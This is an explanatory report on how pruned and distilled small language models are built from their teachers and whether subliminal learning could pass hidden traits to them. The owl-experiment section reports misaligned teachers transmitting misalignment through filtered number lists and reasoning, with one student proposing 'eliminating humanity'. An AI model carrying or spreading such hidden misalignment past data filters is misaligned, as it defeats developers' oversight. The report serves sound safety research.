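# Pruned-and-distilled small language models and hidden trait transfer from their teachers

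## Distillation, pruning and the transfer of traits through unrelated data

Developers make many small language models by cutting parts out of a large model (pruning) and then training what is left to match the large model's outputs (distillation). NVIDIA's Minitron models, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and Mistral's Ministral 3 were all built this way. The method is cheaper than training a small model from scratch. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) derived models of 8 billion and 4 billion parameters from NVIDIA's 15-billion-parameter Nemotron-4, and each needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than training from scratch.

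In distillation, developers train a student model to imitate a teacher model so that it picks up the teacher's abilities. In July 2025, researchers reported that a student can also pick up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits. A trait here is any behavioural tendency, from naming owls as a favourite animal to giving harmful or malicious ("misaligned") answers. The researchers named the effect subliminal learning and saw it almost exclusively when teacher and student had started out as the same model. A pruned student starts out as only parts of its teacher, and nobody has yet shown whether that is enough for subliminal learning to occur.

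### Weights, layers and logits

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The billions of numbers that determine this computation are called weights, or parameters. Training by gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces a measured error called the loss. A model's initialization is the set of values its weights have when a training run begins. These values can be random, but in experiments on language models they usually come from a model that somebody has already trained, called the base model, which developers then adjust further by fine-tuning. Two language models with a shared initialization are therefore usually descendants of the same base model.

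The weights are arranged in layers, often a few dozen. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token and passes on an updated list of the same length. Each position in the list is a hidden channel, so a model with 4,096 hidden channels represents each token by 4,096 numbers at every layer. The same channels run through every layer. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one token to another, while neurons transform each token's list separately.

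After the last layer comes the output head, a matrix that turns the final list of hidden channels into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities, where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$:

$$p(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

### Soft and hard labels

Suppose a teacher and a student have both just processed the words "My favourite animal is the", and that they share an unrealistically small vocabulary of three tokens.

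| Token | Teacher's logit | Teacher's probability | Student's logit | Student's probability | Term in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.92 | 0.50 | 1.95 | 0.70 | −0.168 |
| cat | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.20 | +0.122 |
| owl | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 | +0.139 |

The standard measure of the gap between the two is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, or forward KL:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)=\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

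The three terms in the last column of the table add up to about 0.092. The sum is zero only if the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. "Forward" means that the teacher's probabilities weight the terms, so the loss penalizes the student most for giving low probability to tokens that the teacher rates highly. The reverse KL, which some of the experiments in later sections use, swaps the roles of teacher and student and comes to 0.085 here. Training averages the loss over all positions in a text and pushes each of the student's logits in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's. In the example, this difference is −0.2 for "dog" and +0.1 each for "cat" and "owl".

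This is soft-label distillation, in which the student trains on the teacher's full next-token probabilities. In hard-label distillation, the student trains only on text the teacher wrote. The teacher draws one token from its distribution, and the student trains to make that token more likely. Over many draws, the average push matches the soft-label push, but a single draw is noisy. If the teacher draws "dog", the push is +0.3 for "dog", −0.2 for "cat" and −0.1 for "owl", which is the wrong direction for all three.

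The difference matters for hidden traits because filtering the text does not filter the teacher's probabilities. If every passage that mentions owls is deleted, hard-label data no longer contain the word, but soft labels still include the teacher's 0.20 probability for "owl" at a position where the text reads "dog". Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) note this kind of exposure in their soft-label experiments in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) distilled misaligned teachers into students that began as the same aligned model. More misalignment transferred through the teacher's full probabilities than through its sampled text.

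Minitron-style pruned students train on soft labels. NVIDIA's follow-up, *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), describes training with only a forward KL loss on the teacher and student logits.

### Structured pruning

*Bielik-Minitron-7B* (Kinas, Ociepa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of pruning by what they remove. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, which leaves zeros scattered through the matrices that ordinary hardware cannot use to run faster. Structured pruning removes whole components and leaves a smaller but dense model that runs faster on any machine. It is called depth pruning when it removes entire layers, and width pruning when it makes every layer narrower by removing neurons, attention heads or hidden channels. A hidden channel runs through the whole model, so removing one means trimming nearly every matrix, including the output head.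 Muralidharan and colleagues chose what to remove by running 1,024 sample texts through the teacher and ranking its components by how much they contributed. The student starts with the remaining weights, which are a subset or a projection of the teacher's, and later sections call this partial inheritance. A newly pruned model performs badly, so developers then give it soft-label training on the teacher's outputs, which this report calls recovery distillation.

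### The owl experiments

Cloud, Le and colleagues first described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published the full study in April 2026. Their main experiment started with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. They turned it into a teacher by adding a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, which began "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." This left the teacher's weights identical to the original model's. In other runs, they fine-tuned the preference into the teacher's weights instead, which also worked.

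They then had the teacher continue lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which supplies five numbers and asks for up to ten more, each with at most three digits, and no explanation. Each teacher produced 30,000 completions. A filter removed the between 23% and 38% of completions that broke the format, which Graphcore Research's *Subliminal Learning* gives as one to ten integers between 0 and 999. The researchers drew 10,000 of the remaining completions at random for training.

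The student was a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano with no owl prompt. The researchers fine-tuned it on the numbers, then asked for its favourite animal in many different wordings. It named owls more than 60% of the time, according to Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports 12% for a control student, which was trained the same way on the same kind of numbers, but from a teacher with no favourite. This is the right baseline because fine-tuning a chatbot on 10,000 lists of numbers could easily change its answers about animals for reasons unrelated to owls. Results were similar for other animals and for trees.

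A preference for owls is harmless, so Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher. Jan Betley and colleagues had already shown how to make one by training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. Nature Asia reported in January 2026 that the model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, up from 0% before the training. According to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, students trained on number sequences from a misaligned teacher became more prone to misaligned answers themselves, even though the researchers had also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one student proposed "eliminating humanity" as the best way to end suffering. The result also held for more realistic data.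 When a misaligned teacher wrote step-by-step reasoning for maths problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked aligned, the student still became misaligned, while control students did not.

Skills can also transfer this way, at least when the student already has a weak version of them. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated instructions, and a student fine-tuned on those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at letter counting, compared with the teacher's 95.2%.

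Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that meaningful references to the traits might have survived filtering. Cloud and colleagues had looked for such references by hand and with other language models, but neither method reliably detected the trait. In a later replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple statistical classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance. These results don't prove that the numbers contain no readable hint of the trait. Experiments that change the student model provide stronger evidence against leakage.

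### The same base model, usually

Cloud and colleagues found that numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed on its preference for owls to a GPT-4.1 nano student, but not to a student built on Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Most pairings of different OpenAI models failed too. If the numbers had somehow referred to owls, any competent model should have been able to learn the preference from them, so whatever they carried was specific to the model that produced them. The researchers also proved a theorem, discussed in a later section, that assumes teacher and student start from the same weights.

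GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were the one exception, and did pass animal preferences to each other. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the two models probably having been trained from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights). The *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore states the condition slightly more loosely, as the same "(or behaviourally matched)" base models. Cloud found the restriction reassuring, and told Brodsky in 2025, in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, that it left developers only a limited number of settings to worry about. Tang and colleagues have since measured transfer between models with no common initialization, though it was mostly much weaker.

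A shared base model does not guarantee transfer either. Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the animal result with Qwen2.5-7B and got a smaller effect with Google's Gemma 3 4B. They found almost no effect with Ministral 8B, an older relative of the pruned Ministral 3 models, although teacher and student were copies of the same model.

Trait transfer also depends on the training method. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to them. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer depended heavily on the size of the add-on, with cat preferences passing best at one size and eagle preferences at another, and that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Their title is probably too strong, since Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training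 every weight of the small model Pythia-160M. But recovery distillation normally trains every weight, so a positive result obtained with LoRA can't be assumed to hold for a pruned student.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for why the base model matters so much. In this account, the owl prompt shifts the teacher's hidden channels in a fixed direction, called a steering vector. The shift changes which numbers the teacher produces, in ways specific to that model, and a student that learns to reproduce those numbers ends up with nearly the same shift. In a copy of the teacher, that shift represents owls, but an unrelated model's channels are arranged differently, so training on the numbers does little to push it in the direction that represents owls there.

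Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano clearly share a base model, and GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 clearly do not, but a pruned student is harder to classify. It starts with its teacher's weights but loses some layers or channels, so the weights of the two models cannot simply be matched one for one. The student meets the rule if its weights only have to come from the teacher, but not if both models must have the same weights in the same places throughout. Recovery distillation then changes the surviving weights as well. The GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o exception gives some support to the looser reading, since two models can evidently train separately from a common checkpoint and still pass traits, but presumably neither was pruned. No published experiment seems to have run the owl test on a pruned student and its own teacher. Asking whether the models share a base is therefore not enough, and the open question is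 how much of the teacher a student must inherit, and which parts, before unrelated outputs can pass a trait to it.

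## How a pruned student is built from its teacher's weights

Whether a pruned student still shares a base with its teacher depends first on what its developers copied and changed before recovery distillation began. NVIDIA's Minitron recipe is the best documented case. Developers who lack the teacher's original training data also fine-tune the teacher first, so the model that teaches the student can differ from the one the public can download.

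### Scoring the components

Muralidharan and colleagues draw their 1,024 calibration samples at random from the teacher's training data and record the activations, which are the numbers that the teacher's components produce along the way. This avoids computing gradients, which would take far more memory in a model of 15 billion parameters. For attention head $i$, neuron $i$ and hidden channel $i$, the scores are:

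$$F_{\text{head}}^{(i)}=\sum_{B,S}\left\|\operatorname{Attn}(XW^{Q,i},XW^{K,i},XW^{V,i})\right\|_2$$

$$F_{\text{neuron}}^{(i)}=\sum_{B,S}X\,(W_1^{i})^{T}\qquad F_{\text{emb}}^{(i)}=\sum_{B,S}\mathrm{LN}(X)_i$$

Here $X$ contains the hidden channels of each token as they enter the component, and the sums run over the texts in a batch ($B$) and the positions in each text ($S$). $W^{Q,i}$, $W^{K,i}$ and $W^{V,i}$ are the three input matrices of head $i$, and the head's score measures the length of its output vector. A layer's neurons form its multi-layer perceptron (MLP). $W_1^i$ is the row of weights that feeds neuron $i$, and the neuron's score measures how strongly its input drives it. Layer normalization (LN) rescales the channels before each attention and MLP block, and a hidden channel's score is its size after that rescaling.

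A plain sum lets positive and negative activations cancel, and Muralidharan and colleagues found that other ways of combining them often worked better. They chose to average the absolute values within each text, then take the square root of the summed squares across texts. Suppose a neuron's values are 0.2, −0.6 and 0.4 in one text and −0.3, 0.5 and −0.1 in another. A plain sum gives 0.1, so the neuron looks almost inactive. The averages of the absolute values are 0.4 and 0.3, and the final score is $\sqrt{0.4^2+0.3^2}=0.5$.

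The choice of method matters a good deal. Using this method to cut the 15-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 to 8 billion parameters, without retraining, left a language-modelling loss of 7.18, where loss is the average negative log-probability the model gives to the actual next token. Using the root of summed squares within texts as well gave 8.73, and using variances throughout gave 10.55. Recomputing the scores between successive cuts gained nothing. After brief retraining, versions with one, two and four rounds of scoring all reached a loss of 1.92. NVIDIA's current pruning software still uses 1,024 samples by default.

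They then add up the scores across layers, so each hidden channel gets a single score for the whole model.

None of these scores depends on what a component represents. If a trait relied on a few neurons that barely activate on ordinary web text and code, pruning could remove them without anyone noticing, while a trait that relied on highly active neurons would probably survive. Nobody designed the ranking to protect or remove traits, so which traits lose the components they rely on is largely an accident of the calibration data.

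### Trimming the matrices and folding in heads

After ranking the components, the developers decide how many of each kind to keep. For the Nemotron students, Muralidharan and colleagues listed 15 possible architectures for the 8-billion-parameter model and 18 for the 4-billion-parameter one, then retrained every candidate on about 1.8 billion tokens before choosing. The candidates' relative performance kept changing for roughly the first 300 training steps, which suggests that a model's quality immediately after pruning poorly predicts its quality after retraining. For the later Llama students, NVIDIA set the dimensions by hand, without a search.

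To remove a neuron, the developers delete the weights that feed it and the weights that carry its output onwards. To remove a hidden channel, they delete one row or column from every matrix that reads from or writes to the channels, including the embedding matrix, which gives each token its initial list of numbers. All other weights keep the values they had in the teacher.

Even with copied weights, the student can compute something different from its teacher. A neuron that added up 4,096 weighted inputs in the teacher adds up only 3,072 in the student. Normalization also depends on all the channels together, so deleting some changes the scale of the rest.

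Attention heads are an exception to plain copying. When Muralidharan and colleagues reduced $L$ heads to $K$, they folded the discarded heads into the lowest-ranked survivors, replacing head $i$ with

$$\text{head}_i+(\text{head}_i-\text{head}_{2K-i+1})$$

If 48 heads become 32, for example, the 32nd head absorbs the 33rd, the 31st absorbs the 34th, and so on until the 17th absorbs the 48th. The top 16 heads are unchanged. In models whose heads share some of their matrices, such as Nemotron and Llama, the folding applies only to the query part of each head, which determines what the head looks for. Minitron 4B has 24 heads where its predecessor had 48, so by this formula every one of its query heads began as a mixture of two teacher heads. The Llama students kept all their heads, so they needed no folding.

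### Recovery distillation

The trimmed student then trains on the teacher's logits alone. Muralidharan and colleagues tried several more complex losses before choosing this one. In a test on an older 8-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-3 8B, forward KL alone gave a language-modelling loss of 2.107, and adding the ordinary next-token loss on the real text raised it slightly to 2.117. On a student with half its layers removed, reverse KL did much worse than forward KL, with a loss of 2.665 compared with 2.155.

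They also tried training the student's hidden states to match the teacher's, using a learned linear map to convert the student's shorter vectors to the teacher's length. This helped a little when they had removed half the layers, lowering the loss from 2.155 to 2.141. It did not help Minitron 8B, which keeps all the teacher's layers. After 18.9 billion tokens, that model scored 58.0% on MMLU with the extra loss term and 58.3% without it. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects where guessing earns 25%.

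The usual recipe does not directly train the student's hidden channels to keep the teacher's arrangement. They start in that arrangement, minus what pruning removed, but training can rearrange them as long as the student's logits match the teacher's. This makes it harder to predict trait transfer from the steering-vector account of Blank and colleagues, which depends on teacher and student representing a trait in the same direction.

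Muralidharan and colleagues tested whether the student could learn from the teacher's logits for only the most probable tokens at each position. Keeping 100 or fewer tokens significantly reduced accuracy, and keeping more was never better than using the models' full vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. They therefore used the full vocabulary, so a student in recovery distillation trains on the teacher's probability for "owl" at billions of positions.

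### Teacher correction

NVIDIA owned the training data of the teacher for its first Minitron models, but not that of Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral NeMo 12B. Its researchers found that these two models were poor teachers on NVIDIA's data, and suspected that the mix of tokens differed too much from what the models had trained on. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, they first fine-tuned the teacher on the distillation data, a step they call teacher correction. It takes about 100 billion tokens, at one-fifth of the original peak learning rate. NVIDIA elsewhere gives 94 billion tokens for the Llama teacher, and the paper's August 2024 version gives about 127 billion for Mistral NeMo.

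Correction lowered the language-modelling loss by over 6%. The researchers describe its effect on the teacher's benchmark scores as minor, though some changed by several points. Mistral NeMo's score fell from 65.1% to 62.3% on ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and rose from 42.6% to 47.9% on MBPP (short programming tasks). Benchmark scores don't measure how far the weights moved, but correction used 100 billion tokens, far more training data than the owl students' 10,000 lists of numbers.

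How the student's weights relate to the teacher's depends on when the developers correct the teacher. If they correct it before pruning, the student starts with a subset of its teacher's weights, and both models differ from the one that Meta or Mistral released. If they prune the released model and correct the teacher during distillation, the student starts with a subset of the released weights, and the teacher moves away from the released model as the student trains. The researchers tried both orders with Mistral NeMo, and the students performed about equally well.

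That result is convenient for developers, but it makes the pair harder to classify because we can't infer from the student's quality which order they used. For Llama, the order is fairly clear. NVIDIA describes fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model before any pruning, and a later NVIDIA tutorial uses the same fine-tuned checkpoint both as the model to prune and as the teacher. The released Llama students therefore probably began training as exact parts of the corrected teacher.

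If a researcher downloads Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, gives it the owl prompt and trains one of NVIDIA's students on its numbers, the student is learning from a predecessor of its real teacher. The student descends from the downloaded model through correction, pruning and distillation. The GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o result gives some reason to expect transfer between them, but a failed test would not show that the student could not pick up traits from its real teacher.

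### The two Llama students in numbers

NVIDIA made two students, each with about 4.5 billion parameters, from Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta also pruned to make Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. The width-pruned student, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Width, has 3,072 hidden channels, down from the teacher's 4,096, and 9,216 neurons per layer, down from 14,336. It keeps all 32 layers and all 32 attention heads in each. The depth-pruned student, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, has 16 layers instead of 32 but otherwise has the same shape as the teacher.

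The weight counts follow from these dimensions. The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the teacher's embedding matrix and output head each have 128,256 × 4,096 entries, or 525 million. Each layer has an MLP with three 4,096 × 14,336 matrices and an attention block with two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices and two 4,096 × 1,024 matrices. The table gives the totals in billions and the share of the teacher's entries that each student starts with. It omits the normalization weights, which total less than a million.

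| Component | Llama 3.1 8B | Width-pruned student | Share kept | Depth-pruned student | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding matrix | 0.525 | 0.394 | 75% | 0.525 | 100% |
| Attention | 1.342 | 1.007 | 75% | 0.671 | 50% |
| MLP | 5.637 | 2.718 | 48% | 2.819 | 50% |
| Output head | 0.525 | 0.394 | 75% | 0.525 | 100% |
| Total | 8.030 | 4.513 | 56.2% | 4.540 | 56.5% |

The totals match the models NVIDIA released. The weight files of *Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Width-Base* come to 9.03 gigabytes, or about 4.5 billion weights at two bytes each. The page for *Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth-Base* lists 4.54 billion weights. It also lists 32 layers, which must be a mistake, because 32 layers of that size would add up to the full 8 billion.

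Before recovery distillation, 100% of the student's weights come from the teacher, but they make up only about 56% of the teacher's weights. The student therefore satisfies an argument that requires it to start as part of the teacher, but not one that requires both models to start with all the same weights.

The MLP loses the most in width pruning because the cuts fall on both sides of each matrix:

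$$\frac{3072}{4096}\times\frac{9216}{14336}=0.75\times0.643\approx0.48$$

Attention keeps 75% of its weights, because it keeps all its heads but each reads and writes fewer channels. The embedding matrix and the output head keep an entry for every token, but each entry has 3,072 numbers instead of the teacher's 4,096. Every layer of the teacher therefore still has a counterpart in the width-pruned student, though each counterpart computes something slightly different.

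A rough calculation suggests that width pruning would distort a trait's direction without erasing it. If a steering vector is spread evenly over the teacher's 4,096 channels, cutting a quarter of them leaves 75% of its squared length, and the remainder has a cosine similarity of about 0.87 with the original. The true figure could be higher or lower, because real directions aren't spread evenly and the pruning selects channels by activity.

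Depth pruning removes whole layers. To choose which ones, NVIDIA's researchers removed blocks of 16 consecutive layers and measured the remaining model's accuracy on Winogrande, a test in which the model decides which of two nouns a sentence refers to. Removing layers 16 to 31 (numbered from 1, as in NVIDIA's documentation) left an accuracy of 0.595. Removing the 16 layers that looked least important individually, which were scattered through the model, gave a better language-modelling loss but an accuracy of 0.5, which is chance. The researchers therefore removed layers 16 to 31, so the student keeps layers 1 to 15 and the final layer, 32.

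Until recovery distillation starts, the first 15 layers of the depth-pruned student compute exactly what the teacher's first 15 layers compute. The embedding matrix and output head are also unchanged. The student's last layer, however, receives the output of layer 15 directly, without the changes that the 16 removed layers would have made. The student therefore retains any part of a trait's computation that happens in the first 15 layers, but none that happens in layers 16 to 31.

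After 94 billion tokens of recovery distillation, the width-pruned student scored 60.5% on MMLU and the depth-pruned one 58.7%. The gap was much larger on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, at 41.2% against 16.8%. The depth-pruned student is faster, with 2.7 times the teacher's throughput compared with 1.8 times for the width-pruned one. Later models derive from the width-pruned student, including NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B-v1.1*, a model for reasoning and tool use.

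### What the inherited weights contribute

A pruned student does much better than one with random starting weights, at least early in recovery distillation, so distillation does not simply overwrite the inherited weights. Muralidharan and colleagues pruned Nemotron-4 15B to roughly 8 billion parameters in four ways, then distilled each student, and a randomly initialized model of similar size, on about 1.8 billion tokens.

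| Starting point of the student | KL from teacher before | KL from teacher after | Language-modelling loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer neurons, heads and hidden channels | 6.33 | 0.37 | 2.049 |
| The same, and fewer layers | 5.35 | 0.38 | 2.062 |
| Fewer neurons and heads | 5.07 | 0.42 | 2.101 |
| Fewer layers only | 8.35 | 0.49 | 2.155 |
| Random weights | 12.27 | 2.34 | 3.953 |

All the pruned students start far from the teacher. For comparison, the three-token example in the previous section had a KL of 0.092. After training on 1.8 billion tokens, which is tiny by pretraining standards, all the pruned students have a KL below 0.5, while the randomly initialized student is still at 2.34. The inherited weights give the pruned students an advantage that this much training can't make up for.

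Removing only neurons and attention heads gives the lowest starting KL divergence from the teacher, 5.07, and keeps all the hidden channels. Removing hidden channels as well raises the starting KL, but the student ends up closer to the teacher after distillation. A developer who follows these results will therefore remove hidden channels, even though keeping them would better preserve the teacher's internal arrangement. This choice improves the loss but may weaken trait transfer, though nobody has measured its effect on transfer.

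The depth-pruned student did worst of the four although it was the largest, with 9.39 billion parameters compared with 7.74 billion for the best one. In NVIDIA's published paper, the width-pruned Llama student has a lower initial loss than the depth-pruned one, but in the company's blog post its initial loss is higher. In both, the width-pruned student is ahead after a little retraining.

A longer comparison at 4 billion parameters separates the effect of inheriting weights from that of distillation. A randomly initialized model with ordinary training on 150 billion tokens scored 46.2% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. A model pruned from the 15-billion-parameter teacher scored 50.9% with the same training. Training the randomly initialized model on 400 billion tokens raised its score only to 48.2%. On MMLU, which tests knowledge, both kinds of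 model stayed around chance with ordinary training, at 24% to 26%. The pruned model did better only when it learned from the teacher's logits, scoring 37.8% with the same amount of computation.

*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, from NVIDIA, compares four ways of making an 8-billion-parameter student of Mistral NeMo 12B. Three use distillation, starting from random initialization, pruning of randomly chosen components, or pruning by importance. The fourth prunes by importance and then uses ordinary training. The paper reports the results as loss curves and concludes that pruning gives a significantly better starting point than random initialization and that distillation beats ordinary training.

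The randomly pruned student would be useful in a study of hidden traits because it inherits as many of the teacher's weights as the carefully pruned one, but a worse selection of them. If a trait passed equally well to both students, the number of inherited weights would matter more than which ones were kept. NVIDIA measured only the loss. Its experiments show that inheriting some of the teacher's weights helps a student recover the teacher's general abilities, but not that a specific trait would pass to the student through unrelated data.

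### Ministral 3 and rotated weights

Every starting weight in the Llama students is a copy of one in the corrected teacher. Mistral instead pruned in stages. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes three students with 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters, all derived from the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1. Mistral pruned the parent to 14 billion parameters and trained the result on the parent's logits. It then pruned that model to 8 billion and trained again, and repeated the process for the 3-billion model.

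NVIDIA had already used a short chain of this kind, pruning a 15-billion-parameter model to Minitron 8B and then to Minitron 4B. The 4B model scored 42.5% on MMLU, compared with 37.8% when it was pruned directly from the 15-billion model. The original 15-billion model was still the best teacher for the last step, and Mistral likewise used the 24-billion parent to teach all three students. The smallest student in each family therefore learned from a larger model than the one it was pruned from.

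The reductions after the first step are large.

| Student | Layers | Hidden channels | Neurons per layer | Embedding matrix and output head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 40 | 5,120 | 16,384 | separate |
| Ministral 3 8B | 34 | 4,096 | 14,336 | separate |
| Ministral 3 3B | 26 | 3,072 | 9,216 | one shared matrix |

The MLPs of the 3-billion-parameter model have about 22% as many weights as those of the 14-billion model, which is itself a pruned student. To save parameters, the 3-billion model also uses a single matrix as both embedding matrix and output head. Its 8-billion predecessor has a separate matrix for each, so at most one of the two can have carried over unchanged apart from the cut in channels.

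Mistral ranks layers by the ratio of the size of their output activations to the size of their input activations, and keeps the layers with the highest ratios. It ranks neurons by average absolute activation, much as NVIDIA does. The main difference is that Mistral reduces the hidden channels with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, rather than ranking and deleting channels. It applies PCA to activations collected from every layer to produce one rotation matrix for the entire network, and the student keeps the leading directions.

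Take a model with only two hidden channels which always happen to be equal, and a neuron that reads them with weights 3 and 1. When both channels are 2, the neuron receives 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. Deleting the second channel, as in Minitron, leaves 3 × 2 = 6. PCA finds that all the variation lies along the diagonal and makes the diagonal the single new channel. Its value is $(2+2)/\sqrt{2}\approx2.83$, the neuron's new weight is $(3+1)/\sqrt{2}\approx2.83$, and the product is 8 again. In general, if $R$ holds the directions that survive, a matrix $W$ that reads the hidden channels becomes

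$$W'=WR$$

The new weight of 2.83 appears nowhere in the original model, although it is computed entirely from the original weights. Wherever Mistral has cut hidden channels this way in Ministral, each weight that touches them is likewise a blend of many of the predecessor's weights. The student therefore inherits a projection of the original weights, whereas Llama-3.1-Minitron inherits a subset. Even before further training, comparing Ministral with its predecessor entry by entry would show almost no resemblance unless the rotation were undone first.

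The rotation might even help traits transfer. A direction that represents owls in the parent survives to the extent that it lies within the directions PCA keeps, no matter how many of the old channels it was spread over. But PCA keeps the directions with the most variation overall, and a trait that rarely appears contributes little variation, so it could be lost, just as a weakly activated channel is lost in Minitron's ranking.

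All three students contain an unchanged copy of the parent's 410-million-parameter vision encoder, which turns images into input for the language model. Mistral kept the encoder frozen but gave each student a new layer to connect it to the language model, so copying the encoder does little to transfer traits that sit in the language model itself.

The distillation, like NVIDIA's, uses only forward KL on the parent's logits. In Mistral's experiments, the parent was a better teacher for the 14-billion student than the larger and stronger Mistral Medium 3. For the 3-billion student, a version of the parent trained to follow instructions gave better results in maths and code than the base version. Using that version as the teacher creates the same complication as teacher correction, because the student starts with the base version's weights while its teacher has been trained further.

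The two families also differ in how much training they received. The Llama students had 94 billion tokens of recovery distillation, while *Ministral 3* reports training its models on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. In the Mistral chain, each student after the first starts from a predecessor that distillation has already changed. When Mistral pruned the 8-billion model to make the 3-billion one, the weights had already gone through two rounds of pruning and two of distillation, but the teacher was still the parent of the first student.

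## How much of the teacher survives in the finished student

The Minitron and Ministral students began recovery distillation with weights that came almost entirely from a larger model. NVIDIA then trained its Llama students on 94 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B and 3B on up to 9 trillion, almost 100 times as many. That is more than half of the roughly 15 trillion it used for Llama 3.1 8B, and enough to train a capable model from random weights, so a student could have lost most of what it initially shared with its teacher.

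### What Meta disclosed about Llama 3.2

According to its September 2024 announcement and model card, Meta pruned Llama 3.1 8B in a single step, adjusting the size of some weights as it did so, to get the starting weights for both small models. It then trained the models with logits from both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B as targets. Meta doesn't explain in either document how it chose what to remove or how it combined the two teachers' logits.

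Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, list the dimensions of the three smaller models.

| Model | Layers | Hidden channels | Neurons per layer | Embedding matrix and output head | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | separate | 8.03 billion |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 3,072 | 8,192 | one shared matrix | 3.21 billion |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8,192 | one shared matrix | 1.24 billion |

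These cuts are deeper than NVIDIA's. The Minitron students kept about 56% of the parent's weights, but the 3B model has only 40% as many parameters as the 8B model, and the 1B model has 15%. Their MLPs have 37.5% and 14% as many parameters as the 8B model's. Both students also use the same matrix for the embedding and the output head, as the smallest Ministral does.

The students inherited some of the 8B model's weights. The 70B model supplied logits but, by Meta's account, no weights. If the 70B model had a trait that the 8B model lacked, that trait would have had to pass between models with different starting weights, and in experiments such transfer has mostly failed or been weak.

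### Pairing neurons across two models

Zhu and colleagues wanted to determine from two models' weights whether the models had started from independent random initializations. They count a student as independent if it learned only from another model's outputs, so their test is for inherited weights, not imitation.

The test relies on neurons having no natural order. Shuffling the neurons in an MLP, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the model's outputs. There is therefore no reason to expect two models with different random starts to have similar neurons in the same positions. If the models have the same architecture, the test only has to check whether each neuron in one resembles the neuron in the same position in the other. Pruning shifts the positions, so Zhu and colleagues devised another version for models of different shapes.

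In Llama models, two matrices feed each neuron, the gate projection $G$ and the up projection $U$:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=D\,\big(\sigma(Gx)\odot Ux\big)$$

Here $x$ is a token's list of hidden channels, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, $\odot$ multiplies the two results neuron by neuron, and $D$ carries the products back to the hidden channels. Each neuron has one row in $G$ and one in $U$. Reordering the rows of only one matrix would multiply the wrong numbers together, so the two sets of rows should always move together. The test compares one layer of each model in four steps:

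1. Run the same passages from Wikipedia through both models and record each neuron's gate value, $Gx$, at every token. This gives one list of numbers per neuron, and the lists are equally long in both models even if their hidden channels differ in number.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every list from one model and every list from the other, then find the one-to-one pairing of neurons with the highest total similarity.
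3. Do the same again with the up values, $Ux$, ignoring the first pairing.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two pairings and convert it into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least that high if the pairings were unrelated.

Suppose a student layer has four neurons, and the gate values pair them with the teacher's neurons 5, 2, 7 and 4. If the up values give the same pairing, the rank correlation is 1, and the student's neurons very probably come from those four. If the up values give 8, 6, 3 and 1, the rank correlation is 0, and the gate pairing was probably a coincidence.

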